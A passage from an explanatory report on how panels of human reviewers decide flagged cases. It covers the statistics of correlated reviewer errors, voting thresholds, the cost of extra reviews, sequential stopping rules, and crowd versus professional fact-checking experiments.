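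Correlation also makes a unanimous vote much weaker evidence. Five votes to uphold multiply the odds that a flag is right by 1,024 if the votes are independent, but by only 42 at ρ = 0.2. For a 4–1 vote to uphold, the multiplier falls from 64 to 7. Since the odds start at 1 to 111, at ρ = 0.2 a flag that all five reviewers uphold has a 28% chance of being right, and one upheld 4–1 has a 6% chance.

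Correlated errors change the best threshold. If a missed violator and a wrongful suspension are equally bad, the 5-of-5 rule is best for independent reviewers, with 64 errors. With correlated reviewers it makes about 158, more than the 90 that would result from dismissing every flag unread. A service that considers a missed violator ten times as bad as a wrongful suspension should use 4 of 5 if its reviewers are independent, but 5 of 5 if they are correlated. For a unanimous vote to make a flag more likely right than wrong, a panel of correlated reviewers needs nine members instead of four.

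The 92% ceiling applies to majority voting, and larger panels can still help if the threshold is strict. In this model, a service that used an enormous panel and required 90% of it to agree would suspend about 34 violators and 4 innocent users. Few innocent cases in the model are so misleading that nine in ten reviewers get them wrong, but that follows from the shape of the beta curve, and a real pool may have more.

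### When a larger panel is sure to help

Several theorems say how far Condorcet's result survives when votes depend on each other. They differ mainly in what they assume about the dependence.

Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that votes are independent once everything the voters have in common is fixed. A random draw from a large pool satisfies this, for the reason given above. They cannot assume that voters are right more than half the time on every problem, because some problems mislead nearly everyone. They use a weaker condition, that any accuracy above 50% is at least as common across problems as the accuracy equally far below it. For example, 70% must be at least as common as 30%, and 60% as common as 40%. Under these assumptions, majority accuracy rises with panel size but approaches a ceiling below 100% if there are any misleading problems. If 80% of problems are easy and the other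 20% are misleading, the ceiling is 80%.

The beta-binomial example meets this condition, so each added pair of reviewers makes the majority more accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann also give an example in which the condition fails. Half of all problems are easy, with voters right 99% of the time, and half are slightly misleading, with voters right 49% of the time. One voter is right on 74% of problems, but a very large group is right on only 50% because it gets every misleading problem wrong.

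In that example, accuracy barely falls at ordinary panel sizes. It is 74.2% for three reviewers, 74.1% for five and 73.9% for seven, and it drops to 63% only with about a thousand. But small panels can also lose accuracy noticeably if the cases are more misleading. If reviewers are right 99% of the time on three fifths of cases and 40% of the time on the rest, accuracy falls from 75.4% for one reviewer to 72.7% for five.

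The condition is stricter than it needs to be. If a few cases fool everyone and reviewers are right 84% of the time on all the others, the condition fails, but larger panels are still more accurate. They do no worse on the cases that fool everyone, because a single reviewer would also get those wrong.

Checking the condition requires knowing how q varies from case to case. A service may know only its reviewers' average accuracy and the correlation between pairs of them, and Krishna Ladha proved a theorem for that situation in 1992. Arrhenius and Markström restate it, and for equally accurate reviewers it says that

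majority accuracy ≥ (p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m]

where m is the effective number of reviewers. So the effective number does say something about majority accuracy after all, but only as a guarantee, and a loose one. For 80% reviewers at ρ = 0.2, it promises at least 61% accuracy for a panel of five and 74% for a very large one. One reviewer alone is right 80% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström note that the true accuracy can be much higher than the bound, since the theorem ignores everything about the votes except their averages and pairwise correlations.

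The guarantee is more useful when ρ is low. It implies that a large enough panel will beat a single reviewer, whatever the pattern of dependence, if

ρ < (1 − 1/(2p))²

This limit is 0.20 for reviewers who are right 90% of the time, 0.14 at 80%, 0.08 at 70% and 0.03 at 60%. Weak reviewers therefore need to be almost independent before simply using more of them is certain to help.

### Opinion leaders and influence between reviewers

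The same limit appears in a model that Boland, Proschan and Tong proposed in 1989, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgement. For a panel reviewing flagged cases, the leader could be a risk score that the software displays beside each case. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that the resulting correlation is ρ = π² if the leader and the voters are equally accurate. A correlation of 0.2 then corresponds to reviewers who copy the leader 45% of the time.

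When the leader is wrong, a reviewer votes correctly only by ignoring the leader and judging the case correctly, which has probability (1 − π)p. If this probability is above one half, a large enough panel will outvote the leader's mistakes. If it is below one half, a very large panel reproduces the leader's verdict. For reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, the probability equals one half at π = 37.5%, or ρ = 0.14. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 100% if π is below that value and the leader's 80% if π is above it.

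At ρ = 0.2, just past that line, enlarging the panel still helps at first. Accuracy is 85.6% with three reviewers and 86.9% with five, and it peaks at 87.2% with seven before slowly declining. A service that tested panels of three, five and seven would see accuracy rise each time and might wrongly conclude that nine would be even better.

Some kinds of influence between voters don't limit the accuracy of large groups. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large group will converge on the right answer if the average covariance between its members becomes small as the group grows. This can happen in a social network where people mostly influence their neighbours, since two members of a large network are usually far apart. It can also happen after deliberation, as long as nobody is too influential.

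Pivato's condition suits large electorates better than it suits panels, because all the reviewers on a panel look at the same case file. If misleading cases cause the correlation between reviewers, it is just as high in a panel of 101 as in a panel of three, and the condition fails.

Who influences whom could still matter if reviewers discuss the rules in a shared forum and then vote separately. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, simulated voters who have no information of their own and who imitate or oppose the people they meet, including committed leaders who never change their minds. Networks dominated by a few well-connected members produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly met their neighbours. Real reviewers have information of their own, so the effect may differ in size, but the result suggests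 that a forum with a few dominant voices is riskier for a reviewer pool than many small conversations.

### Why one correlation figure does not settle the answer

Pairwise correlation measures how often two reviewers are wrong together, but not how often a third is wrong with them. Kaniovski calculated that if three jurors are each right 75% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, their majority verdict could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time.

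For three reviewers who are each 80% accurate, the same calculation gives a panel accuracy between 78.4% and 92.8%. At both ends of this range, any two reviewers are wrong together on 7.2% of flags. At the top, whenever two reviewers are wrong, the third is too, and the majority corrects any mistake made by only one reviewer. At the bottom, the three are never all wrong on the same flag, but two of them are wrong together often enough to make the panel less accurate than a single reviewer.

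Kaniovski also proves two theorems whose results differ because they make different assumptions about what ρ leaves unspecified. In the first, jurors' votes have no correlation beyond the pairwise kind, and positive correlation always reduces majority accuracy. It can even make a jury less accurate than its members. If each juror is right 55% of the time and ρ = 0.4, his formula gives 54.5% for three jurors and 52.0% for five. The second theorem uses a voting pattern that is as close as possible to independent voting, given the required accuracy and correlation. In that case, correlation has no effect on majority accuracy.

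If software draws the reviewers at random from a large pool and they vote separately, their votes are independent within each case, so mistakes cannot occur only in pairs. For three reviewers with 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.2, this narrows majority accuracy to between 83.6% and 88.7%, so the majority is always more accurate than a single reviewer.

Results under strict thresholds are much harder to predict. The correlated rows in the next table all have an average accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.2. The last column shows the results of applying a 5-of-5 rule to the 9,999 wrong flags in the running example.

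| How accuracy varies between cases | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Very large majority | Innocent users suspended under 5 of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No variation (ρ = 0) | 89.6% | 94.2% | 100% | 3 |
| 44% of cases obvious to everyone, 64% accuracy on the rest | 83.6% | 86.1% | 100% | 34 |
| Reviewers copy an opinion leader 45% of the time | 85.6% | 86.9% | 80% | 108 |
| Beta-binomial | 85.1% | 87.2% | 92.0% | 109 |
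| One case in 21 fools everyone, 84% accuracy on the rest | 88.7% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 477 |

In the four correlated rows, the accuracy of a five-member majority varies by only six percentage points, but the number of innocent users suspended by a unanimous panel varies by a factor of 14. The row with the best majority accuracy at three and five reviewers has by far the worst result under unanimity, because it includes about 476 innocent users whom every reviewer would misjudge, and a panel of any size would vote unanimously to suspend them.

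A service that wants a strict threshold should therefore use cases whose true answer it knows to measure how often whole panels are unanimous and wrong. Estimating ρ from pairs of votes won't give it that rate. If every reviewer gets many of the same cases wrong, the service could show reviewers more of the account's history, correct the training guide, or escalate such cases to someone with access to different evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann make a related point about democracy, that educating voters matters again once large groups are fallible, because it can turn misleading problems into easy ones.

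## Cost models and simulations: what further reviews buy

Each reviewer added to a panel prevents fewer errors than the one before, so at some point the next review costs more than the mistakes it prevents. That point comes sooner when reviewers make the same mistakes. Services can often save more by changing when and on which cases they ask for another vote than by changing the size of the panel.

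### Reviews per error avoided

Suppose a service decides 1,000 flagged cases by majority vote, and each reviewer judges 80% of cases correctly, whether the flag is right or wrong. With one reviewer per case, the service makes 200 errors. With three whose errors are independent, it makes 104, so 2,000 extra reviews avoid 96 errors, or about 21 extra reviews per error avoided. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the beta-binomial model from the previous section gives 149 errors with three reviewers, and avoiding each error takes about 39 extra reviews.

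| Change in panel size | Errors avoided, independent | Extra reviews per error avoided | Errors avoided, ρ = 0.2 | Extra reviews per error avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | 96 | 21 | 51 | 39 |
| 3 to 5 | 46 | 43 | 21 | 96 |
| 5 to 7 | 25 | 81 | 11 | 179 |
| 7 to 9 | 14 | 145 | 7 | 286 |

The service should keep adding reviewers as long as

(errors avoided) × (harm of an error) > (extra reviews) × (price of a review)

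If a review costs $1 and an error does $60 of harm, a service that assumes its reviewers are independent will choose panels of five. If the correlation between reviewers is actually 0.2, it should use panels of three, because the fourth and fifth reviewers cost $2,000 per 1,000 cases and prevent about $1,240 of harm.

Stopping once the result is settled reduces the number of reviews needed without changing any decision. Two matching votes decide a panel of three, so the third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree. Going from one reviewer to three then takes 14 extra reviews per error avoided instead of 21, or 25 instead of 39 at ρ = 0.2.

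Reviews prevent far fewer errors when nearly all the flags are wrong. In the running example, a 5-of-5 panel of independent reviewers makes only 26 fewer errors than dismissing every flag unread, and it takes 50,445 reviews to do so, or about 1,900 per error avoided. Stopping at the first vote to dismiss reduces this to under 500. At ρ = 0.2, the panel makes more errors than dismissing everything, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, dismissing everything is better even if the reviews cost nothing.

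*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a version of the stopping rule for a single item that software has read from a document. Review pays if

(chance of error before review) − (chance of error after review) > (price of review) / (harm of an error)

If the software is wrong on 10% of items and 4% are still wrong after review, checking is worth the money only when an error costs more than about 17 times as much as a review. If 10% are still wrong after review, checking is never worth the money. The same rule applies to a panel, using the panel's error rate and the total price of its reviews.

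The cost of a review should include the delay it causes. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), checking one AI draft makes other tasks wait, and the cost of the review includes that extra waiting. A panel size that is worthwhile when the queue is short may therefore be too large when the queue is long.

### How many randomly drawn users are enough

In *Crowdvoting Judgment*, Wagner (2020) calculated how few randomly drawn users a company needs to judge each complaint. Juries of players in online games inspired the model. In the model, the panel must be right at least 98% of the time, punish at most 1% of innocent users, and miss at most 1% of violations.

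In the simulations with correlated reviewers, half of the complaints are justified. Reviewers' accuracy is spread evenly between 75% and 100% on innocent content and between 50% and 100% on violations. Wagner tried different voting thresholds to find the smallest panel that met all the targets.

| Correlation between reviewers' abilities | Reviewers needed | Votes needed to uphold |
| --- | --- | --- |
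| 0 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 10 (a case with 9 goes to an expert) |

All three thresholds are below a majority because these reviewers often miss violations but rarely uphold a wrong flag.

The correlation in this table is between reviewers' abilities, not between their errors on a case. At 0.99, the members of a panel are almost equally skilled, but two members who are each right 75% of the time still err independently. In the previous section's measure, 0.99 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.05 on innocent content and 0.11 on violations. Since the members are drawn at random, the correlation makes most sense if some cases are easier for everybody.

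Wagner's panel sizes are therefore too small for reviewers who share many mistakes. The model assumes that every reviewer is right at least half the time, so a large enough panel is almost always right. In the beta-binomial example, most reviewers are wrong in 8% of cases, so no panel of any size can meet these targets.

When violations are rare, even a panel that met the targets could suspend more innocent users than violators. In the running example, it could suspend up to 100 innocent users and about 89 violators.

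Choosing the right threshold can matter more than adding reviewers. Wagner finds that when reviewers are right 80% of the time on innocent content and 60% on violations, 28 independent reviewers can meet the targets. The panel upholds a flag if 12 or more reviewers vote that the content is a violation, dismisses it if 10 or fewer do, and sends the case to an expert if exactly 11 do. Under a simple majority rule, even 75 reviewers miss 4% of violations.

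The reviewers in this model are unpaid volunteers, so the number of votes they will cast limits the size of each panel. Wagner assumes five million players a day, each willing to judge five cases. At one complaint per ten players, each case can get 50 votes, and the panels are right 99.8% of the time. At one complaint per two players, each case gets ten votes, and accuracy falls to 90%.

Paid staff handle whatever the volunteers can't. Wagner assumes these staff are never wrong and cost about 17 cents a case, for 30 seconds' work at $20 an hour. At that price a company would have no reason to pay a panel, so juries make sense in this model only because the volunteers are unpaid.

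### Asking for one vote at a time

A service can ask for votes one by one and stop when it has enough. Wagner compares three ways of doing this for reviewers who are right 80% of the time on innocent content and 60% on violations:

- A fixed panel always collects 28 votes.
- A hybrid rule uses the same panel and threshold but stops when the remaining votes can't change the result. It needs 21 votes on average.
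- A lead rule stops when votes to dismiss are nine ahead or votes to uphold are three ahead. Wagner reports an average of 54 votes.

The last figure looks like a calculation error. On innocent content, 80% of votes are to dismiss, so the lead for dismissing grows by an average of 0.6 per vote and reaches nine after about 15 votes. On violations, the lead for upholding grows by an average of only 0.2 per vote, but it has to reach only three, which takes about 14 votes. The overall average is therefore about 14 votes, as Wagner's own formula also shows.

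Wagner's lead rule also allows a rate of nearly 2% for each kind of error, while the fixed panel allows 1%. To meet the 1% limits, the lead rule requires leads of eleven and four. It then takes about 19 votes on average, still fewer than either alternative, so Wagner's advice to prefer fixed panels over the lead rule is unjustified.

A lead rule suits the running example, where most flags are wrong and one vote is usually enough to dismiss them. Suppose the service suspends an account once votes to uphold the flag lead by four, and dismisses the flag once votes to dismiss lead by one. The next table compares this rule with a 4-of-5 panel that stops once its result is settled, assuming reviewers are right 80% of the time.

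| Rule | Error correlation | Reviews per case | Violators suspended | Innocent users suspended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 66 | 67 |
| Lead rule | 0 | 1.7 | 68 | 29 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 65 | 474 |
| Lead rule | 0.2 | 1.9 | 65 | about 470 |

If reviewers' errors are independent, the lead rule makes better decisions than the panel with a third fewer reviews. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.2, the rule still needs fewer reviews, but its decisions are no better than the panel's.

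More flexible rules need not use a constant lead. In *CrowdScreen*, Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues treat every combination of yes and no votes as a point on a grid. At each point, the rule can accept the item, reject it or ask another person. The algorithm looks for the rule that asks the fewest questions on average, given the base rate, the reviewers' two error rates, the overall error allowed and a cap on questions per item.

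In one of the paper's examples, 60% of items should pass, reviewers wrongly pass 20% of bad items and wrongly reject 25% of good ones, and the overall error must stay below 5%. With a cap of 14 questions, the best simple grid uses about 3.85 questions per item, compared with about 5.6 when questioning stops at a set number of yes or no votes.

Some of this saving comes from giving up on close cases. After ten votes each way, the algorithm may guess and spend the money on other items, since only the overall error rate counts. Guessing is reasonable when filtering photographs for a shop, but harder to defend to someone whose account is at stake. A service can instead limit the error at every stopping point, but this costs more and may be impossible under a tight cap.

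*CrowdScreen* assumes that reviewers are equally accurate, all items are equally hard and errors are independent. Parameswaran, Boyd and colleagues relax all three assumptions in *Optimal Crowd-Powered Rating and Filtering Algorithms* and let the rule start from a machine's estimate for each item. They represent correlated errors as differences in item difficulty. In one example, reviewers are wrong 40% of the time on the hardest tenth of items and 10% of the time on the rest, which works out to an error correlation of about 0.07.

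The newer algorithms reduced error by up to 30% at the same cost in a test on 25,000 assignments from an online course at Stanford, each graded by about ten students. But the test treated the grade that best fitted all the students' grades as correct, so it would not detect a mistake that most of the graders shared.

### Giving better reviewers more weight

If some reviewers are much better than others, giving the better reviewers' votes more weight can replace extra votes. Wagner weights each vote by the reviewer's accuracy instead of using the optimal weights described earlier, so a reviewer who is right 90% of the time counts one and a half times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. In simulations, this simpler method does less than 1% worse on average than the optimal weights.

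Weighting votes helps more when reviewers' skill varies more widely. With an average accuracy of 60%, a panel with equal votes needs 122 reviewers to meet Wagner's targets. If everyone's accuracy is between 50% and 70%, weighting reduces this only to 104. If accuracy is spread from 0 to 100%, 27 reviewers are enough, because weighting lets the panel rely on its best members.

Wagner also reports that weighting reduces the panels of 11, 17 and 23 to 9, 13 and 17. The real reduction may be smaller, because the formulas weight each vote by the reviewer's accuracy on violations or on non-violations, depending on which the case is, and a service doesn't know that until the panel has decided. The problem shows in one of Wagner's examples, where a single vote from someone who is right at most 90% of the time supposedly meets the 98% target. This problem doesn't affect the comparison in the previous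 paragraph, where reviewers are equally good at both kinds of case.

A service could need more than 16,000 test cases to measure a reviewer's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. Wagner suggests using about 100 and assuming the reviewer's true accuracy is at the low end of the margin of error. A reviewer who gets 80 of them right would then count as 70% accurate.

Large platforms can also estimate reviewers' error rates from the decisions they make in their ordinary work. *QUEST* (2021) describes CLARA, a Facebook system that uses these decisions to estimate how often reviewers make each kind of mistake and how common violations are.

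### Sending only some cases to a panel

Extra reviews are wasted on cases that a single reviewer would get right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a service with a limited review budget should rank cases by the expected saving from review, then work down the list until the saving reaches zero. Each further case saves less than the one before, so returns diminish as more cases are reviewed, just as they do when more reviewers are added to a panel.

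The hard part is predicting where a second opinion will help. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for Reddit's volunteer moderators that predicts how each member of the team would vote on a post. It recommends a panel when it predicts that members will disagree with one another, or that most of them will disagree with the first moderator.

One simulation compared several ways of choosing which cases go to a panel, using 107,620 social media comments that five people each had rated for toxicity. For each test comment, the simulation drew one rating at random as the initial decision. If the comment went to a panel, the simulation drew a second rating, then a third if the first two disagreed. A decision counted as correct if it matched the majority of all five ratings.

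The best method chose comments where the first reviewer's vote differed from the predicted majority. Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel this way was almost as consistent as sending all of them. In a smaller, more realistic test, where paid participants applied an actual subreddit rule against rudeness, similar consistency required sending about 60%. Each panel case needs up to two extra votes, so the average is at most about 1.6 reviews per comment in the first test and 2.2 in the second.

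Assigning extra reviews by predicted disagreement alone did not improve consistency in the toxicity data. If raters are split 3–2, another randomly drawn vote is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority, so it does little to settle the disagreement.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, found a similar difference in 142,658 online comments. An inexpensive AI model's confidence in its answer was almost unrelated to how much people disagreed about a comment, but it best predicted which automatic decisions would be costly enough to escalate. A better predictor of human disagreement, based on the model's answers to several narrower questions, did not help reduce costs.

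In Yadav's cost model, the expected cost of leaving a comment up is the harm of a missed violation multiplied by the share of people who consider the comment toxic. The expected cost of removing it is the harm of a wrongful removal multiplied by the share who don't. If 30% consider it toxic and either mistake costs $10, leaving it up costs $3 on average and removing it costs $7. Escalation is worthwhile only if it costs less than $3.

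Venire's simulations measure consistency, not accuracy, so a mistake that most raters share counts as a correct answer. In the toxicity test, the simulated panelists were among the five people whose majority vote determined the correct answer, which makes the panels look better. Because the software learns from reviewers' votes, it may learn their shared mistakes. Its prediction would then match a mistaken first reviewer's decision, and it would recommend no panel.

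Moderators interviewed for the project worried about workload and delay. One pointed out that if a decision takes three days, everyone may have stopped reading the post by then.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated the cost of reviewing cases in order of importance. They simulated reviewers working through tweets from a single day in 2022, starting with those that software rated most likely to be hateful and that were attracting the most engagement. The software was too inaccurate to remove tweets by itself, but the top 3.2% of its ranking contained about half of the hateful tweets.

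With the staff Twitter reported having, this process prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets, averaged across six languages. Preventing 80% of that exposure in German would cost about $21 million a year, less than half of the maximum fine of €50 million under the German law then in force. A company that expects regulators to enforce such a law can use the fine as the harm figure in the stopping rule.

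### Checking AI-flagged benefit payments

The same kind of calculation applies outside content moderation. Chohlas-Wood simulated human review of possible errors in SNAP, the US food assistance program, in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (November 2026). From October 2027, states will have to pay part of benefit costs if 6% or more of their payments, by dollar value, are wrong.

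The simulation uses real audit records but hypothetical AI flags. It assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags are right. One reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. In the alternative, reviewers search the cases that a statistical model rates as risky, without AI flags. Each part of a case then takes ten minutes, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of correcting any errors in it.

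Twenty-seven states and other jurisdictions started at or above 6%. The AI flags alone brought 19 of them below 6%, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two combined brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both worked, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

The results depend on how good the reviewers are. If they correct only 60% of the real errors that AI flags, AI flags alone succeed in 17 jurisdictions and the combination in 24. If they correct all of them, those numbers rise to 21 and 27. Better reviewers also reduce the advantage of using AI. Risk scores alone cost seven times as much as the combination when a search without flags succeeds 50% of the time, but only 2.8 times as much when it succeeds 80% of the time.

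Under the main assumptions, a reviewer corrects one error for every 1.6 flags checked, at a labor cost of about $5. Expanding a panel from one reviewer to three takes far more work, with 21 to 39 extra reviews for each error avoided. The first review is more efficient because most of the flags are right and, without it, all of the errors would go through.

The simulation never assigns two reviewers to the same flag, but its assumptions can be used to estimate what a second could add. If each reviewer corrects 60% of the real errors they check, and a second reviewer rechecks every flag the first dismissed, then together they correct 84% when their mistakes are independent. Each additional correction takes about 2.7 further checks. When their mistakes are correlated at ρ = 0.2, they correct 79%, and each additional correction takes about 3.4 further checks.

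Second reviews look this cheap partly because, in the simulation, a wrong flag wastes five minutes but never leads a reviewer to change a correct payment. Real reviewers would sometimes make that mistake, and it would happen more often if flags were acted on whenever either of two reviewers upheld them.

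## Experiments: lay panels judging news articles flagged by an algorithm

Cost models must rely on an assumed rate of reviewer accuracy, but experiments with news articles measure it, at least against the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. Reviewers' accuracy matters to platforms because Facebook alone has about 2 billion daily users, while the world has only a few hundred fact-checking organisations.

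In two experiments, crowds of laypeople did somewhat worse than a single professional on comparable measures. The papers still reached nearly opposite conclusions, partly because they scored crowds differently. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) found that a small crowd could match professionals, while *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found that none of the crowds tested performed as well as one professional.

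### The Facebook experiment

Facebook gave Allen's team 796 articles that its software had flagged because they concerned civic or health topics, looked likely to be false or misleading, or were spreading widely. Signs of falsehood included comments expressing disbelief and pages with a history of sharing misinformation. The team dropped 299 articles whose headline and opening sentence made no factual claim, and 34 with dead links, then chose 207 of the rest at random. A panel that sees only headlines would therefore have had no factual claim to judge in more than a third of the articles Facebook supplied.

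Three freelance fact-checkers independently researched each of the 207 articles, spending up to half an hour on each. The lay raters were 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rated 20 articles after reading the headline and opening sentence, and half the raters also saw the publisher's web address. They took an average of 36 seconds per article. Both groups rated the articles on seven scales, such as how true, reliable and unbiased they were, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score.

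The panels were simulated, and their members never met. For each article, a computer drew equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from the roughly 100 people who had rated it, and averaged their scores. It did this 1,000 times for each panel size from 2 to 26.

### How close the crowd came to professionals

The first measure is the correlation between the crowd's scores and the average of the three fact-checkers' scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

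| Who rated the articles | Correlation with the fact-checkers' average |
| --- | --- |
| 8 lay raters, publisher shown | 0.58 |
| 12 lay raters, publisher hidden | 0.57 |
| 22 lay raters, publisher shown | 0.66 |
| 1 journalist (calculated) | about 0.70 |
| 4 journalists | 0.81 |

The fact-checkers' scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. The lay panels' 0.58 is not significantly lower, so Allen and colleagues conclude that eight lay raters who see the publisher do about as well as a fact-checker. But with only 207 articles, the 0.58 has a margin of error of 0.07 either way, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

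The comparison also favors the crowd because averaging three fact-checkers' scores cancels out some of their individual quirks. Almost anyone's ratings will therefore correlate better with the average than with one fact-checker's scores. The eight raters' correlation with a single fact-checker works out to only about 0.50, assuming that the fact-checkers spread their scores equally widely. The paper plots this comparison in its supplement.

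The journalists in the table are a fairer comparison. Four of them, recruited for another study, researched the same 207 articles, and their combined ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average, which implies about 0.70 for one journalist alone. So 22 lay people who each spent about half a minute on a headline agreed with the fact-checkers almost as closely as one journalist who researched the story, but much less closely than four journalists combined.

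Adding more lay raters probably wouldn't close that gap. Fitting the variance formula from the section on correlated reviewers to the scores for 8 and 22 raters gives a correlation that levels off at around 0.72. This is a rough estimate from two published figures, but it fits the paper's finding that performance had mostly stopped improving by 26 raters.

The crowd's major advantage is its low cost. At the rate the researchers paid, ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article. Increasing the number of raters from 8 to 22 costs another $1.25 per article and raises the correlation by 0.08.

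### From ratings to decisions

The researchers also tested how well the crowd separated articles that the fact-checkers had mostly rated "true" from all the others, because a correlation doesn't measure how many of a service's decisions will be right. In the terms used for panels, a flag on a true article is a wrong flag.

The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the crowd gives a randomly chosen true article a higher score than a randomly chosen untrue one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. It levelled off at about 26 raters, at 0.86 if they saw the publisher and 0.83 if they didn't.

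A panel judges articles one at a time and needs a cutoff score below which it upholds the flag. If the scores of true and untrue articles form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.86 corresponds to judging about 78% of each kind correctly, not 86%. The results from Allen's team are consistent with this. Crowds of 26 were right on 74% of the articles that divided the fact-checkers and 83% of those on which all three agreed.

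So these crowds of 26 were about as accurate as a single reviewer in the running example, who is right 80% of the time. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a crowd with a cutoff strict enough to uphold only 1% of wrong flags would uphold about 21% of right ones. In the running example, it would suspend 19 of the 90 violators and about 100 innocent users.

News is an easier setting in this respect than the running example, where only one flag in 112 is right. Allen and colleagues describe most of the headlines Facebook supplied as implausible, so those flags were probably right far more often.

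Panels that vote may also do a little worse than these crowds. The raters also classified each article as true, misleading or false, which is closer to voting, and those answers gave similar but somewhat weaker results. Averaging detailed scores preserves the difference between confident and hesitant judgements, which is lost in a vote.

### When the experts disagree

All three fact-checkers gave the same answer on only 49% of the articles. On 42%, two agreed and one differed, and on 9% all three gave different answers. Two fact-checkers chosen at random would therefore have agreed on 63% of articles.

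Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the fact-checkers' disagreements. The researchers vetted the fact-checkers, had them practise on 20 articles, and discussed the disagreements with them, finding that they were reasoned. The published correlations also imply that two of the fact-checkers agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.81, while the third had a correlation of only about 0.53 with each of them. A different trio might well have reversed some of the 2–1 verdicts.

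This makes the crowd's 74% on the divided articles hard to interpret. Suppose the reference verdict is wrong on 15% of those articles, and the crowd's mistakes are unrelated to the fact-checkers'. A crowd that was really right 85% of the time would then score

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%

The second term counts articles that the crowd and the fact-checkers both misjudge, which the scoring treats as successes. If laypeople and professionals tend to misjudge the same articles, that term grows and the score overstates the crowd's accuracy.

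The 83% is more informative because it covers articles on which all three professionals agreed, so few of the crowd's errors on them are likely to come from a wrong reference verdict. The crowd still got about one in six of these articles wrong. But the raters saw only a headline and a sentence, so they had much less information than the fact-checkers.

### Balanced draws and simple random draws

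Under a simple random draw, a panel's political makeup varies by chance. Of Allen's raters, 54% preferred the Democrats. If software drew panels of eight from them at random, only 27% of panels would have four members from each side, and about 30% would have at least six from the same side. A balanced draw instead picks four raters at random from each side.

Balancing a panel by party makes its verdicts more stable on articles that divide the parties. If 70% of one party and 30% of the other would uphold a flag, and the pool is evenly split between them, four reviewers from each party give as stable an average as nine or ten drawn at random. Balancing makes no difference on articles that both parties see alike.

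If the pool is lopsided, balancing a panel by party also changes the likely verdict. When four fifths of the pool belongs to the first party, a random panel gives the same flag 62% support on average, while a balanced panel gives it 50%. Whether balance improves accuracy depends on which party is right about the article.

Allen's team balanced its crowds between Democrats and Republicans partly to avoid accusations of liberal bias. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on nonpolitical articles, but a crowd of 26 Democrats was not significantly better than a balanced one. However, crowds made up only of Democrats, of people with more political knowledge, or of high scorers on a test of analytic thinking needed roughly half as many members to reach the fact-checkers' 0.62.

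The method depends on knowing which groups to balance. American politics has two sides of similar size, but Allen and colleagues warn that in other settings a majority could use its numbers to get falsehoods about a minority rated as true.

Mechanical Turk workers are not representative of a platform's users under either kind of draw. They had signed up to do paid tasks and chose to accept this one. Their average age was 35, 38% were women, and 66% had at least a bachelor's degree. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that a nationally representative crowd might do worse. The experiment is a fair guide if a platform hires the same kind of workers, as Allen and colleagues suggest. If it invites random users instead, its panels will consist of those who accept, who for political news may be the people with the strongest opinions.

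The raters also had little reason to cheat, because their answers had no effect on what anyone saw. An earlier study of news publishers suggests that this may not matter much, since the crowd's performance hardly changed when participants were told that their ratings would influence what social media users saw.

### Judging news within three days

Godel and colleagues tested crowds on newer stories. They sorted low-quality news sites known for publishing false stories into left-leaning, right-leaning and neither. Each day, they took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each group. They sent the full articles to professional fact-checkers and to about 90 American adults recruited through a survey firm. All of them had to respond within 72 hours of publication. Over 39 days, they collected 12,883 lay evaluations of 135 articles.

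The reference verdict was the fact-checkers' most common answer. As a benchmark, the researchers measured how often one fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the others. They describe the results in Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*:

| Method | Crowd's score | One professional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer of a random or politically balanced crowd | below 63% | 72.8% |
| Most common answer of a politically knowledgeable crowd | 64% | 72.8% |
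| Best machine-learning models using the crowd's answers | 68% | 69.4% |

The professional benchmark in the last row is lower because those models were tested on a different set of the articles. A model using answers from 25 ordinary people and a model using answers from 10 people with high political knowledge both reached 68%. As in Allen's study, choosing knowledgeable raters cut the number of reviews needed by more than half.

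Even a politically balanced crowd did not come near the benchmark, which is itself probably low because the fact-checkers could only research online. Godel's team expects they would have agreed more often if they had also done slower work such as phoning sources.

### Asking raters to search first

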